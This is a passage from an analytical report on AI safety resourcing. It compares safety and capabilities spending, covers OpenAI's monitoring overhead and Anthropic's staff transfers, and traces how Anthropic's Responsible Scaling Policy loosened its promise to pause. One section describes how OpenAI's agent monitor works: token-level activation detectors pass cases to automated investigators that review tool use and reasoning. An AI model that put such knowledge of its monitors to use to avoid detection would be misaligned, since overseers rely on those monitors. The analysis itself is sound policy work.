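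OpenAI paused a significant number of Astra workloads until it could move them to more secure systems, and it put safety and alignment work at the front of the queue. This gave safety researchers a clear advantage. The priority matters only while there is a queue, but during those weeks it may have been more useful to a safety team than a somewhat larger budget.

### What the 20% for monitoring measures

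OpenAI's other 20% figure is unrelated to the Superalignment promise. It is the estimated compute needed for the monitoring system that OpenAI described on 18 August 2026, as a percentage of "the inference compute being monitored", which includes the compute a model uses to generate attempts during reinforcement learning.

The monitoring system covers all reinforcement learning and testing in which a model uses tools, provided the model is at least as capable as OpenAI's Sol. In August, OpenAI extended it to every other use of Astra with tools because of that model's hacking abilities. The system does not cover pre-training or reinforcement learning without tools. If monitored work made up 30% of OpenAI's compute use, monitoring would increase the total by 6%.

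The design explains much of the overhead. Small detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token, the short piece of text a model produces at each step. They pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which use more compute the further a case goes. The investigators look at how the agent used its tools, its written reasoning where available, and the whole sequence of events. The 20% figure is an average, and the overhead varies a great deal between workloads.

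Some of this spending is probably not new. OpenAI already monitored its internal coding agents and some of its largest reinforcement learning runs, which it considered its riskiest work, and it now also monitors runs it used to leave out. The 20% covers all of this monitoring, old and new, so the increase since July is presumably smaller.

OpenAI has made the monitoring a requirement and set no end date. The company also says it will not bill customers for the monitoring, according to *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026). This makes the monitoring the most lasting of OpenAI's 2026 changes, because its cost rises automatically as the company runs more agents. By comparison, investigating the Hugging Face attack was a one-off expense, and experts told Fortune (2026) that the compute for it probably cost between $4 million and $15 million.

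Monitoring protects the company and the public from models that already exist. It may produce useful data for alignment researchers, but it does not give them chips for their own experiments. The percentage is also a poor measure of effort. If OpenAI's engineers found a way to do the same monitoring with half the compute, the figure would drop to about 10% with no loss of safety.

### The people Anthropic moved

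Anthropic's main published shift of 2026 was to move staff to safety work. It has taken dozens of technical staff from its model-building teams to work "indefinitely" on alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). On 30 November it was still moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders.

The 100 people are about 2% of Anthropic's 5,300 or so employees. If "dozens" means about 50, the two rounds together come to roughly 3%. The transfers must be a larger share of the model-building teams, since many employees work in sales, law, policy and other departments, but Anthropic has not said how large those teams are. It also has not said how large its safety teams were before the transfers, so outsiders can't tell whether they grew by a tenth or doubled.

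"Indefinitely" means that Anthropic has set no date for the first group's return, not that the move is permanent. Nolan does not say how long the second group's move will last. Anthropic could also hire replacements, which would bring the model-building teams back to full strength within months and still leave the safety teams larger.

Only some of the transferred staff's work will be alignment research. Engineers who know how to run models cheaply for millions of customers are probably well suited to running monitors on the same scale. Others will make Anthropic's models harder for criminals and hostile governments to steal. That also protects the company's most valuable property, so Anthropic would have good commercial reasons to pay for it even if it cared nothing about safety.

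The new teams will also need compute. If each of 100 people used as much AI as OpenAI's median researcher did in November, they would use about $60 million worth a year at list prices, not counting the compute needed to train experimental models. Anthropic would pay less than list price for its own models, but it would still have to find the chips to run them. It has announced no compute budget to go with the transfers. Without a secure budget, safety researchers can run short of compute, as OpenAI's Superalignment team did.

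### How many people work on safety

No frontier developer publishes a regular count of its safety staff, so the available numbers come from former employees, journalists and occasional remarks by executives.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in April 2024, told Fortune (2024) that about 30 people there had been working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI roughly as capable as a person at most tasks. He said about 16 were left by August 2024. Kokotajlo knew the people involved, but he had resigned because he lost trust in the company's leaders, and his figures depend on his own judgement of whose work counted.

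In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (March 2026) suggested that everyone in the industry focused on making AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight. A large airliner holds perhaps 300 people, and Olson called the underlying estimate rough.

| Who | Number | Date | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Superalignment team | About 25 | May 2024 | Members remaining when OpenAI closed the team, from Kahn |
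| OpenAI staff working on AGI safety | About 30, falling to about 16 | 2024 | Kokotajlo's estimate, from Fortune |
| AI companies together | One planeload | March 2026 | Rough estimate by Olson |
| Anthropic staff moved to safety and security | Dozens, then more than 100 | November 2026 | Amodei's statement, from Nolan; excludes existing safety staff |

The counts use different definitions, so they cannot show a trend. But Olson's estimate is clearly out of date. If the industry had about 300 safety staff in March, Anthropic's two rounds of transfers alone would raise the total by about half once the second is complete.

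Counts based on job titles or team membership are also becoming less reliable. OpenAI researcher Aidan McLaughlin told the newsletter and show MTS in August that his job, and those of many colleagues, were increasingly shifting towards aligning the models. Such a researcher may still belong to a training team and so be left out of a count of safety staff. But someone who splits the week evenly between making a model more obedient and making it better at programming shouldn't count as a full safety researcher either. OpenAI is also hiring specialists, including people to study how countries or companies could verify an agreement to slow AI down.

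### What the other developers disclose

Google DeepMind has published growth rates for its main AGI safety team but not the team's size. In an August 2024 post on the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment researchers, the team reported that it had grown by 39% in 2023 and by another 37% in 2024 up to that point. It had therefore nearly doubled, but that could mean growing from 20 people to 38 or from 100 to 190.

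Meta, Elon Musk's xAI and the leading Chinese developers seem to disclose even less, and no comparable figures for their safety staff or safety compute appear to be public. They may still have sizeable teams. Every developer has a reason to keep its promises vague, because a company that publishes nothing avoids the scrutiny that OpenAI drew by naming a percentage in 2023.

Existing rules do little to make AI companies disclose the resources they give to safety. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, commits signatories to giving their risk managers suitable staff, money and compute, but they need not publish the amounts. As a listed company, Anthropic must report its total research and development costs, but American accounting rules do not require it to separate spending on safety from spending on capabilities.

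### A disclosure that outsiders could use

A useful report would give a developer's total compute for a quarter in a standard unit, such as hours on a named type of chip, and then divide it among pre-training, reinforcement learning, other research, serving customers and safety. Readers could then tell whether Chen's 5% to 10% was a share of all compute or only of training compute.

Companies should break down the safety figure, because monitoring, security, tests for dangerous abilities and alignment research serve different purposes. Projects that improve both safety and the product, such as training with human feedback, should have a separate line. Otherwise a company could raise its safety share by relabelling work it would have done anyway. A short description of the largest projects on each line would make relabelling easier to spot.

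Companies should report how much compute teams used, since a budget shows only what executives intended. They should also report how much extra compute safety teams requested and received. If OpenAI had published those two numbers, the public would have learned of the Superalignment team's difficulties within months, instead of when its leaders resigned.

The best measure of staff is full-time equivalents, which count a researcher who spends half the week on alignment as half a person. The company would report this figure for each safety team and for the teams that build models. When it announces a transfer, it should also say how long the move will last and whether it will replace the people who left.

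Developers would object that exact compute figures help rivals work out how large the next model will be. They could publish percentages and the yearly growth in total compute, and show the underlying numbers only to an auditor or an embedded evaluator. The growth figure is essential because safety's share of compute can rise while capabilities research speeds up. The auditor would also need the company's records of which team ran which job, since a summary from executives would leave outsiders relying on the people who divided the compute.

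## Comparing safety spending with capabilities spending

No frontier developer publishes accounts detailed enough to compare safety spending with capabilities spending, so anyone making the comparison has to work from scattered figures. Depending on which figures they choose, capabilities spending can be anywhere from about 10 times safety spending to more than 10,000 times. Globaia's *Artificial Intelligence Observatory*, an online collection of AI statistics, puts it at 200 to 1,200 times and adds that the ratio "depends on how you count".

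The ratio of safety spending to capabilities spending depends on what each figure includes. Safety spending may cover only grants to outside researchers, which are fairly easy to add up, or it may also include developers' own safety work. Capabilities spending may cover the compute that developers use for research, their whole research and development budget including salaries, or all the data centres that technology companies are building. Data-centre budgets are the easiest of these to find, but they include the most money that has little to do with making models more capable.

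### Grants against data centres

The 13 funders on Manifund's list will give about $1.85 billion in 2026 if its estimates hold. For comparison, Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (October 2026) gives the capital spending that four technology companies plan for the same year. Amazon plans about $220 billion, Google's parent Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion, for a total of up to about $740 billion.

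$1.85 billion ÷ $740 billion = 0.0025, or 0.25%

By this measure, the companies spend $400 for every dollar that funders give to safety. But much of the $740 billion goes toward serving customers. Amazon, Microsoft and Google rent computers to other businesses, and Amazon also builds warehouses. The five frontier developers with the most resources probably use less than half of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *Most AI compute probably doesn’t go to frontier AI*. The safety figure also leaves out all the safety researchers whom developers employ.

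Long-term contracts would distort the ratio even more. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) adds up roughly $800 billion in computing deals that Anthropic has signed. Some run until 2036, so dividing one year's grants by that total would compare them with up to ten years of computing spending.

### Grants against research compute

A fairer comparison uses what developers spend on compute to build new models. Epoch AI separated this spending from other costs at three companies with usable data: Anthropic and the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai.

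| | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, January to September 2025 | Z.ai, January to June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and development compute | $4.1B | $142M | $183M |
| Compute for serving customers | $2.7B | $38M | $9M |
| Staff | $2.9B, including other costs | $48M | $72M |
| Other costs | Counted with staff | $86M | $48M |
| Research compute as a share of all expenses | 42% | 45% | 59% |

The Chinese figures come from stock market filings, but Epoch had to estimate Anthropic's from press reports. According to Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings* (2026), the company's prospectus later showed that it had spent $7.33 billion on compute and infrastructure in 2025. Epoch's $6.8 billion estimate for compute was therefore about 7% too low. Total operating expenses were $12.65 billion, well above Epoch's estimate of $9.7 billion.

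Anthropic's spending has risen steeply since then. It spent $8.95 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, and Tom's Hardware estimates that at least $5.93 billion of this went to training, research and the company's own use of Claude. Doubling that gives about $11.9 billion for the year. The true figure is probably higher, because the company spent much more in the second quarter than in the first.

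No similar accounts exist for the other large developers, so an industry total requires a guess. If OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI each spend as much on research compute as Anthropic, the five together will spend about $59 billion in 2026. That may well be too low, because Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2025, while Anthropic had significantly fewer, though probably more than a million. Google is harder to compare because Epoch does not know how much of DeepMind's computing supports Google's ordinary business, according to its *AI Chip Users Documentation*.

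The $1.85 billion in grants is about 3% of $59 billion, a ratio of 1 to 32. Changing the denominator makes the ratio more than 12 times as large, with no increase in safety funding. At MiniMax and Z.ai, staff cost between a third and two-fifths as much as research compute. Adding staff costs in a similar proportion for the five developers would lower the ratio to about 1 to 44.

### Adding developers' own safety work

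Developers usually don't disclose what share of their compute goes to safety, but in September 2026 Anthropic published a snapshot of how it divides its compute in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. According to Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, about 6% of the compute Anthropic used for AI research in one sample week in July went to safety. The share was 12% for research that AI itself carried out.

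A share of 6% means capabilities research got about 16 times as much compute as safety research. If Anthropic kept to that share all year, its safety compute would cost about $700 million, well over a third of what all 13 funders expect to give. This estimate is rough because it applies one week's percentage to a whole year and to a total that includes some internal use outside research. Even so, it shows that counting only grants leaves out a large amount of safety spending.

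If the other four developers also devoted 6% of their research compute to safety, the five would spend about $3.6 billion on it. Adding the grants brings the total to $5.4 billion, compared with $56 billion for other research compute, a ratio of about 1 to 10. This estimate is generous because the grants include money for training and policy work, and there is no evidence that every developer matches Anthropic. If the other four devoted only 2%, the ratio would fall to about 1 to 16.

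| Safety spending counted | Capabilities spending counted | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's and Mercor's gifts to outside researchers, at most $55M in a year | Four companies' capital spending, $740B | 1 to 13,000 |
| 13 funders' grants, $1.85B | Four companies' capital spending, $740B | 1 to 400 |
| 13 funders' grants, $1.85B | Five developers' research compute and staff, about $81B | 1 to 44 |
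| 13 funders' grants, $1.85B | Five developers' research compute, about $59B | 1 to 32 |
| Anthropic's safety compute | Anthropic's other research compute | 1 to 16 |
| Grants and five developers' safety compute, $5.4B | Five developers' other research compute, $56B | 1 to 10 |

Anthropic's own ratio is the most useful of these because both figures come from the same company and the same week. The ratio of grants to capital spending is a fair measure of how small philanthropy is compared with the technology industry, but a poor guide to how developers divide their research effort.

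Outside grants for safety research may also be growing more slowly than capabilities spending. They will more than triple between 2025 and 2026 if Manifund's estimates are right, while Anthropic's compute for training, research and internal use grew almost fivefold between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026.

The research share of compute also changes quickly, so old percentages can be misleading. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) cites Epoch estimates that OpenAI put about three-quarters of its compute spending into research and development in 2024 but only about half in 2025. At Anthropic, the share of compute spending that went to something other than paying customers, which includes free users as well as research, rose from at least 62% in 2025 to at least 73% in the first half of 2026.

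### Work that belongs on both sides

Some projects, such as training on human feedback, could count as either safety or capabilities work. Anthropic counted work that advanced both equally as capabilities work, so it calls its 6% figure for safety conservative. If another 10% of its research compute had gone to such projects, Anthropic could have reported 16% for the same week under a looser rule. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company also acknowledges compute is an imperfect measure, because some safety research depends more on people. Safety's share of the whole research budget could therefore be higher than its share of compute.

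Westover and Sheffield (2026) take a stricter approach in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*. They want a definition that would let regulators limit the compute used for capabilities, even if companies relabelled their work to escape the limit. They would rather count a harmless project as capabilities work than let a project that speeds up AI pass as safety, and they see little need to argue over work that uses hardly any compute. The simplest rule would count everything an AI company does as capabilities work, but then a company would gain nothing by moving compute to safety. As a compromise, they would count everything except narrowly defined safety activities.

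Someone would still have to check the labels. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes starting with a log of every computing job, recording details such as the chip-hours it used, who ran it and on which model. Dean and Larsen do not think this would be enough against a company determined to cheat, but they think auditors could limit the error to about 6% with further measures. That would be accurate enough to confirm a cut in capabilities research from 66% of compute to 20%, as in their example. But if the error applied to a company's total compute, it would be larger than everything Anthropic reported spending on safety.

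Gan, an economist, has estimated how much this uncertainty matters. In Gan's model, a regulator sets fixed shares of compute for safety, capabilities and customers before knowing how safety research works. Gan tried 13 possibilities. In the ten where safety work did not also advance capabilities, the regulator's choice raised the probability of catastrophe by at most 0.28 percentage points compared with a fully informed choice. In the other three the increase was much larger, reaching 5.9 points in the main case. Learning whether safety work also advanced capabilities would have removed that increase, but learning whether safety research was unproductive would not have reduced it. These results depend on assumed inputs, but they suggest that regulators should put more effort into classifying safety work than the small sums involved might seem to justify.

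### Safety scores that rise with capability

The same overlap affects attempts to measure what safety spending achieves. Researchers often track progress with benchmarks, standard tests that give each model a score. *Safetywashing* (2024) examined how closely dozens of models' scores on safety benchmarks followed their general abilities, such as knowledge and reasoning, and the amount of compute used to train them.

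"Safetywashing: Do AI Safety Benchmarks Actually Measure Safety Progress?" found that many safety benchmarks correlated highly with both general capabilities and training compute. Ranking models by their scores on these benchmarks therefore gives nearly the same order as ranking them by general ability. A developer could train a larger model, do no extra safety work, and still report a better safety score. The paper calls this "safetywashing" and proposes reserving the term "AI safety" for research goals that can be separated from general capability in the data.

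A safety benchmark that correlates with general ability can still be useful, because if larger models make fewer dangerous mistakes, their users are safer. But a rising score does not by itself show that a safety team's money was well spent. For better evidence, a developer could compare two models of similar general ability, one trained with the new safety method and one without it.

The proposed definition would also exclude some useful work. Training on human feedback, for example, might not qualify because it also improves general performance. A definition that works for measuring progress may therefore be too narrow for deciding which research to fund.

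### Counting publications

Counting publications is one way to measure safety's share of research without company accounts. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023) cites an estimate that only 1% to 3% of AI publications are about safety. That figure is now several years old and covers the whole field of AI, most of which has nothing to do with frontier models.

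For *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026), a blogger gathered 59 posts from OpenAI, 86 from Anthropic and 233 papers from Google DeepMind, and used a Gemini model to judge from their titles which were about safety. Safety's share of publications rose at OpenAI, rose slightly at DeepMind and fell clearly at Anthropic. The blogger suggests that Anthropic may be doing as much safety research as before while its product teams publish more.

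The method has weaknesses. It counts a short blog post as much as a year of experiments, and a title rarely shows whether a project serves both safety and capabilities. Developers also have commercial reasons to keep their best capabilities research secret and fewer reasons to hide safety results, so safety probably makes up a larger share of their published research than of all their research.

### The proposal to spend a third

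Bengio, Hinton and colleagues called on large technology companies and public funders to devote "at least one-third of their AI R&D budget" to safety and ethical use. If the rest all went to capabilities, the ratio of safety to capabilities spending would be at least 1 to 2. The signatories included three winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. *Science* published the final version of the paper in May 2024.

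Developers can often make a model more capable by training a larger one with more compute. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues think that many safety problems will not be solved this way and need direct research. For example, greater scale improves some aspects of a model's robustness (its reliability in unfamiliar situations) but leaves others unchanged or makes them worse. They argue that more research may bring progress because relatively few people have worked on these problems, and that being unprepared would do far more harm than preparing too early.

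These reasons support a large increase, but they do not show that one-third is better than a quarter or a half. The number is most useful as a statement of priority, and Bengio, Hinton and colleagues describe it as comparable to the funding for capabilities. They also count a broad range of work, including monitoring, interpretability, reducing bias, assessing risks to society and building defences against misuse. A company could therefore reach a third more easily under their definition than under Anthropic's stricter count.

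Anthropic would still be far short of a third on compute. A third of the $5.93 billion it spent on training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026 is almost $2 billion. That is more than all 13 funders expect to give all year, and more than five times what Anthropic's 6% implies for the same six months.

A spending share measures effort and not results. A company could meet the target by relabelling projects, buying compute that its safety teams can't use well, or funding research that only raises scores on benchmarks that follow general ability. Even honest spending brings diminishing returns. In Gan's main scenario, a developer gives 50% of its compute to capabilities research, 5% to safety and 45% to customers. Half of what it learns about safety needs no dedicated compute, and the other half grows with the square root of safety's share:

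learning compared with the starting rate = ½ + ½ × √(safety's share ÷ 5%)

Raising safety to a third of all research compute would increase its share of the developer's total compute from 5% to about 18%. The safety teams would have nearly four times as much compute, but the formula gives a learning rate only about 46% higher.

The timing of safety spending also matters. Gan compares two plans that cost customers the same amount, starting from an assumed 75% probability of catastrophe. Keeping safety at a constant 14.8% of compute lowers that probability to 57.7%. Starting with more than a third of compute and reducing the share as models improve lowers it to 51%, because early discoveries protect against more of the danger still to come. Checking only the average share would not reveal this difference.

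Supporters of a spending target can reply that nobody yet has a good enough measure of results to replace it. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues point out that tests can reveal a dangerous ability but can't reliably show that a model lacks one. A company also controls its budget directly, but it can't promise a scientific breakthrough. A minimum share would at least prevent executives from cutting safety spending whenever a product needs more chips. Besides a spending target, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues want developers to show, with evidence that outsiders can check, that their plans keep risks within acceptable limits.

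That reply justifies a minimum share as one rule among several, provided that an auditor checks how the company classifies its work. It doesn't justify assuming that a company is safe because it spends a third on safety. The target also doesn't specify what a company should cut to spend more on safety. If the compute in Gan's scenario came from capabilities research, the developer would take about 19.8 months instead of 18 to reach the final level of capability, whereas if it came from serving customers, there would be no delay.

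Gan concludes that Anthropic should take extra safety compute from capabilities research, because so much of its compute already goes to work other than serving paying customers. The case is less clear for a company like OpenAI, which spent about half of its compute spending on research in 2025. For such a company, the better source of safety compute depends on how much computing power customers could use once capabilities research no longer needed it.

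## Safety frameworks and their conditions for stopping

Unlike spending targets, safety frameworks are supposed to specify when a developer should stop, before a particular model is ready and a launch date is at stake. METR introduced the idea in 2023, Anthropic was the first to adopt it, and more companies joined through the Seoul pledge of 2024. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the twelve frameworks that existed by December 2025.

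### From a named danger to a halt

A safety framework starts with a danger and an account of how a model could contribute to it. Frameworks most often cover biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. For example, a developer might worry that someone with a basic science education could make a known pathogen with a model as their tutor.

The developer then sets a capability threshold. OpenAI has two for biology. A model reaches "High" if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. It reaches "Critical" if it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it could do all the engineering itself once connected to laboratory equipment.

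Next, the developer tests the model. Testers have to bring out everything it can do, because a determined attacker may get it to complete tasks that it fails when given clumsy instructions. By METR's count, only seven of the twelve frameworks commit to bringing out a model's full capabilities in testing.

If a model is above the threshold, its developer must have stronger safeguards. Some protect the model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, because a thief who copies them can run the model without any filters. Others limit what ordinary users can get from the model, for example by blocking answers about weapons.

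A condition for halting commits a developer to stop releasing or developing a model if the safeguards are missing. Nine of the twelve companies have conditions for halting release and eight have conditions for halting development, but only six have both: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and the Emirati company G42. Amazon, xAI and the South Korean company Naver have conditions for release alone, so they could decide that a model is too dangerous to release and still keep developing it in-house.

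Testing is the weakest step. Anthropic (2026) described a "zone of ambiguity" in biology, where its models pass most of the quick tests. It can therefore no longer argue convincingly that the risk is low, but passing those tests doesn't show that the risk is high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous. Such studies also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. Anthropic applied the stronger safeguards anyway, which was practical in that case. A company will find it much harder to halt a training programme on evidence that its own scientists consider inconclusive.

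### Anthropic's promise to pause

In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-2 was for less capable models, and ASL-3 was for models that needed stricter protection, such as those that could help people with modest resources make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic left ASL-4 and higher levels largely undefined and hoped to define them later. It said it would pause if it could not put the right safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. It called the policy a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless it could keep the risks acceptable. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) repeats this description.

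Anthropic's promise to pause always had an exception. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund of the research organisation GovAI, traces how it widened. In 2023, Anthropic allowed itself to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe that AI could help prevent. Under the second version of the policy, published in October 2024, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then make a serious effort to persuade the US government to regulate. It put this exception in a footnote. Many people thought the promise was binding, and Williams and Freund say Anthropic failed to correct them.

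Anthropic loosened other parts of the policy too. In October 2024, it replaced tests specified in advance with a general duty to show that its models were far enough from each threshold. It also extended the interval between full assessments from three months to six. Anthropic admitted at the time that it had finished its latest tests three days late and that some lacked basic techniques for bringing out a model's abilities. It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk.

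In May 2025, Anthropic activated ASL-3 safeguards for the first time. The same month, it removed sophisticated insiders from the list of attackers that ASL-3 security had to stop. Anthropic reasoned that the main biological danger came from large numbers of users getting past a model's filters, so a few employees who could steal the model made little difference. That may be correct, but Anthropic narrowed the standard when it first had to meet it.

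### Why Anthropic rewrote the policy

Version 3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 24 February 2026 and removed the promise to pause. Anthropic now separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It will keep its ASL-3 protections whatever its rivals do. Stronger measures, including security good enough to stop most states from stealing a model, are now recommendations for the industry.

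Two new documents partly replace the old promise. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, which must assess the overall danger from its models, including some that it uses only in-house, and explain why the company is going ahead. Its Frontier Safety Roadmap sets public goals for safety work. Anthropic grades its own progress toward these goals but does not treat them as hard commitments.

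Anthropic gave three reasons for the rewrite. The ambiguous tests had weakened its case for asking other companies and governments to act. Politicians in Washington had shifted their focus towards competitiveness and growth. Some of the safeguards required at higher levels might also be impossible for one company to build, and Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible". The company could technically have kept its promise by defining the higher levels to be easy to meet, but it thought this would defeat the purpose.

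A collective action problem underlies all three. If a careful developer stops and the others carry on, those with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful developer loses its ability to study the best models. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, acknowledges that this situation "has not yet arisen". The company gave up the promise because it expected to face the situation later.

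Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist and the officer responsible for the policy, explained the change to Shakeel Hashim for Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses*. Kaplan said Anthropic had hoped its promises would lead to a treaty or legislation, but neither had come. He did not think Anthropic would have "any real credibility to talk about risks at all" if it stopped training frontier models while others went ahead.

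Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, was more concerned that the old policy put staff under pressure to play down what a model could do, because declaring that it had crossed a threshold could trigger very expensive safeguards or even a pause. He also thought the policy's goals were too ambitious to be motivating. He compared them to aiming for a world record in a 5K, when he would run faster by aiming for a personal record.

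Removing the penalty for an honest assessment should make it easier for companies to be honest, but it also means that much less happens when the assessment is alarming. Karnofsky's argument applies to any rule that penalizes a company for what it finds. Another remedy would be to let someone outside the company decide whether a model has crossed the threshold.

### When Anthropic must still delay

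Anthropic kept two conditions under which it must delay. Both involve a "highly capable" model, its term for one that crosses its threshold for automating AI research. The first applies when Anthropic has such a model, or will soon have one, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it. Anthropic must then delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.

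The other situation arises if there is strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or is close to having one, has contained the risk. Anthropic must then match or exceed their overall protection, and delay until it does.

If instead Anthropic and two rivals are all close to a highly capable model and one of the rivals is careless, neither clause applies, because Anthropic has no clear lead and not all of its competitors are safe. Anthropic can then go ahead without a strong safety argument, although its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the Risk Report if the decision depends heavily on comparisons with rivals. A single careless rival is therefore enough to release Anthropic from any duty to delay, even though a race is probably most dangerous in this situation.

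### The critics' case

Hashim accepts the argument that withholding a dangerous model does little good if a competitor releases one just like it, but is troubled by the loss of the principle that a company should not build what it can't confidently make safe. Anthropic writes that it "cannot" commit to some practices alone, and Hashim thinks "will not" would be more accurate.

Williams and Freund also reacted badly at first. A pause by Anthropic would have been a costly and therefore believable sign of danger, and they doubt that a Risk Report admitting to unacceptable risk would cause the same alarm. They also worry that other companies will copy the weaker promises but not the new reports. They argue that if the problem really is collective, Anthropic should push harder for regulation. They suggest it could also have promised minimum staffing or investment for its safety goals, which would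 have cost relatively little.

They nevertheless came to a more positive view. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep. None of its existing safeguards became weaker.

The most important change may be the starting point. Under the old policy, Anthropic began with strong safeguards and needed a reason to lower them. It now begins with weaker safeguards and raises them if it has a clear lead or other companies raise theirs. The two policies can lead to the same result when a careless rival is close behind. But when the evidence about rivals is unclear, as it usually is in an industry that keeps its best models secret, the old policy favoured caution, while the new one lets Anthropic continue.

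The argument was still going on in October 2026, when the policy advocate Nathan Calvin listed the rewrite among reasons to doubt Anthropic's commitment to safety. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Amodei answered by listing decisions that had disadvantaged the company, including delaying its Mythos model and supporting California's AI safety law, SB 53. Such decisions are evidence of good intentions, but they do not restore a rule that would bind Anthropic if its intentions changed.

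### A threshold that Anthropic has met

Anthropic's revised policy includes a threshold for automated AI research because such research could lead to recursive self-improvement, which could bring every other dangerous ability very quickly. A model meets the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at up to about five times their cost. A "dramatic acceleration" also meets it, which means that AI progress happens at twice its normal rate and automation is plausibly a substantial cause.

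Twice the rate means two years of progress in one year. Because AI progress multiplies, the difference is larger than it sounds. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times as much compute and makes algorithms three times as efficient:

normal year: 3 × 3 = 9-fold progress

doubled rate: 9 × 9 = 81-fold progress

Researchers who became twice as productive would not necessarily achieve this, because doubling the work on a project does not always double the results.

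Anthropic has reworded the threshold repeatedly. Until February 2026, it also had a lower threshold, for a model that could do all the work of an entry-level researcher. If a model crossed it, Anthropic had to make a case that it had dealt with the risks of a misaligned model. On 10 February, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower threshold, but said that this was becoming harder to rule out with confidence. Two weeks later, it removed that threshold in version 3. In July, Anthropic added a condition to the higher threshold, that AI progress must actually be speeding up. The threshold would not be met if AI made research dramatically faster but other obstacles kept overall progress steady.

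Anthropic itself decides whether it has met the threshold. Its experts draft the Risk Report and colleagues criticise it, but the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decisions on the assessment and any resulting plans. In February 2026, Amodei and Kaplan, both founders of the company, held these positions.

The August 2026 Risk Report put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), METR had access to an unredacted version and calculated a factor of 1.97 from Anthropic's figures. In Anthropic's example, that would mean about 76-fold progress in a year instead of 81-fold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold.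 Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not.

Available measurements are not precise enough to settle whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that METR's broader study estimated a speed-up of roughly 2x, with a plausible range of about 1.3x to 3x. The threshold lies in the middle of that range. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, concluded from the same study that Anthropic seemed to have crossed it already.

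On 10 November, Anthropic announced in a stock market filing that it had met the threshold, based on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, it had judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. Zinner points out that both can be true, because the policy lets Anthropic act on an acceleration it expects but has not yet observed. This is sensible, since by the time a speed-up shows in test results, the research behind it is already over. But it makes the decision hard to check, because Anthropic has not published enough of its forecasts for outsiders to judge them.

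When the threshold is met, Anthropic must do more safety work. It must complete ambitious research projects on security, keep central records of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for suspicious behaviour by people or models. It must also test Claude's alignment systematically and get better at finding flaws in its own safeguards than the outsiders it pays to look for them. It must report on all of this, and at least one outside expert must review the report.

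None of these duties requires Anthropic to stop. Before version 3, if a model doubled the pace of progress, Anthropic would have had to put safeguards in place before continuing, unless the exception for rivals applied. Now it has to delay only in the two situations that depend on competitors. It is also unclear whether the clause about a large lead could already apply, because Anthropic has not said how soon it expects a model to cross the threshold.

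Twenty days after the filing, Anthropic announced its 14-day wait and its postponement of pre-training. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* reports that Amodei would extend the postponement if the company was not satisfied with its safety work by January. The policy allows such steps but did not require them. Amodei has also written that the company would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, but he gave no threshold or test for stopping.

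### Four frameworks compared

In the table below, Anthropic's entry describes the July 2026 version of its policy. The other three describe the versions that METR compared in December 2025.

| Developer | What triggers a halt | Training or release | What changes if a rival goes ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A highly capable model without a strong safety case, if Anthropic has a clear lead; or protection weaker than that of competitors who have all contained the risk | Both | The duty to delay lapses if a careless rival is close |
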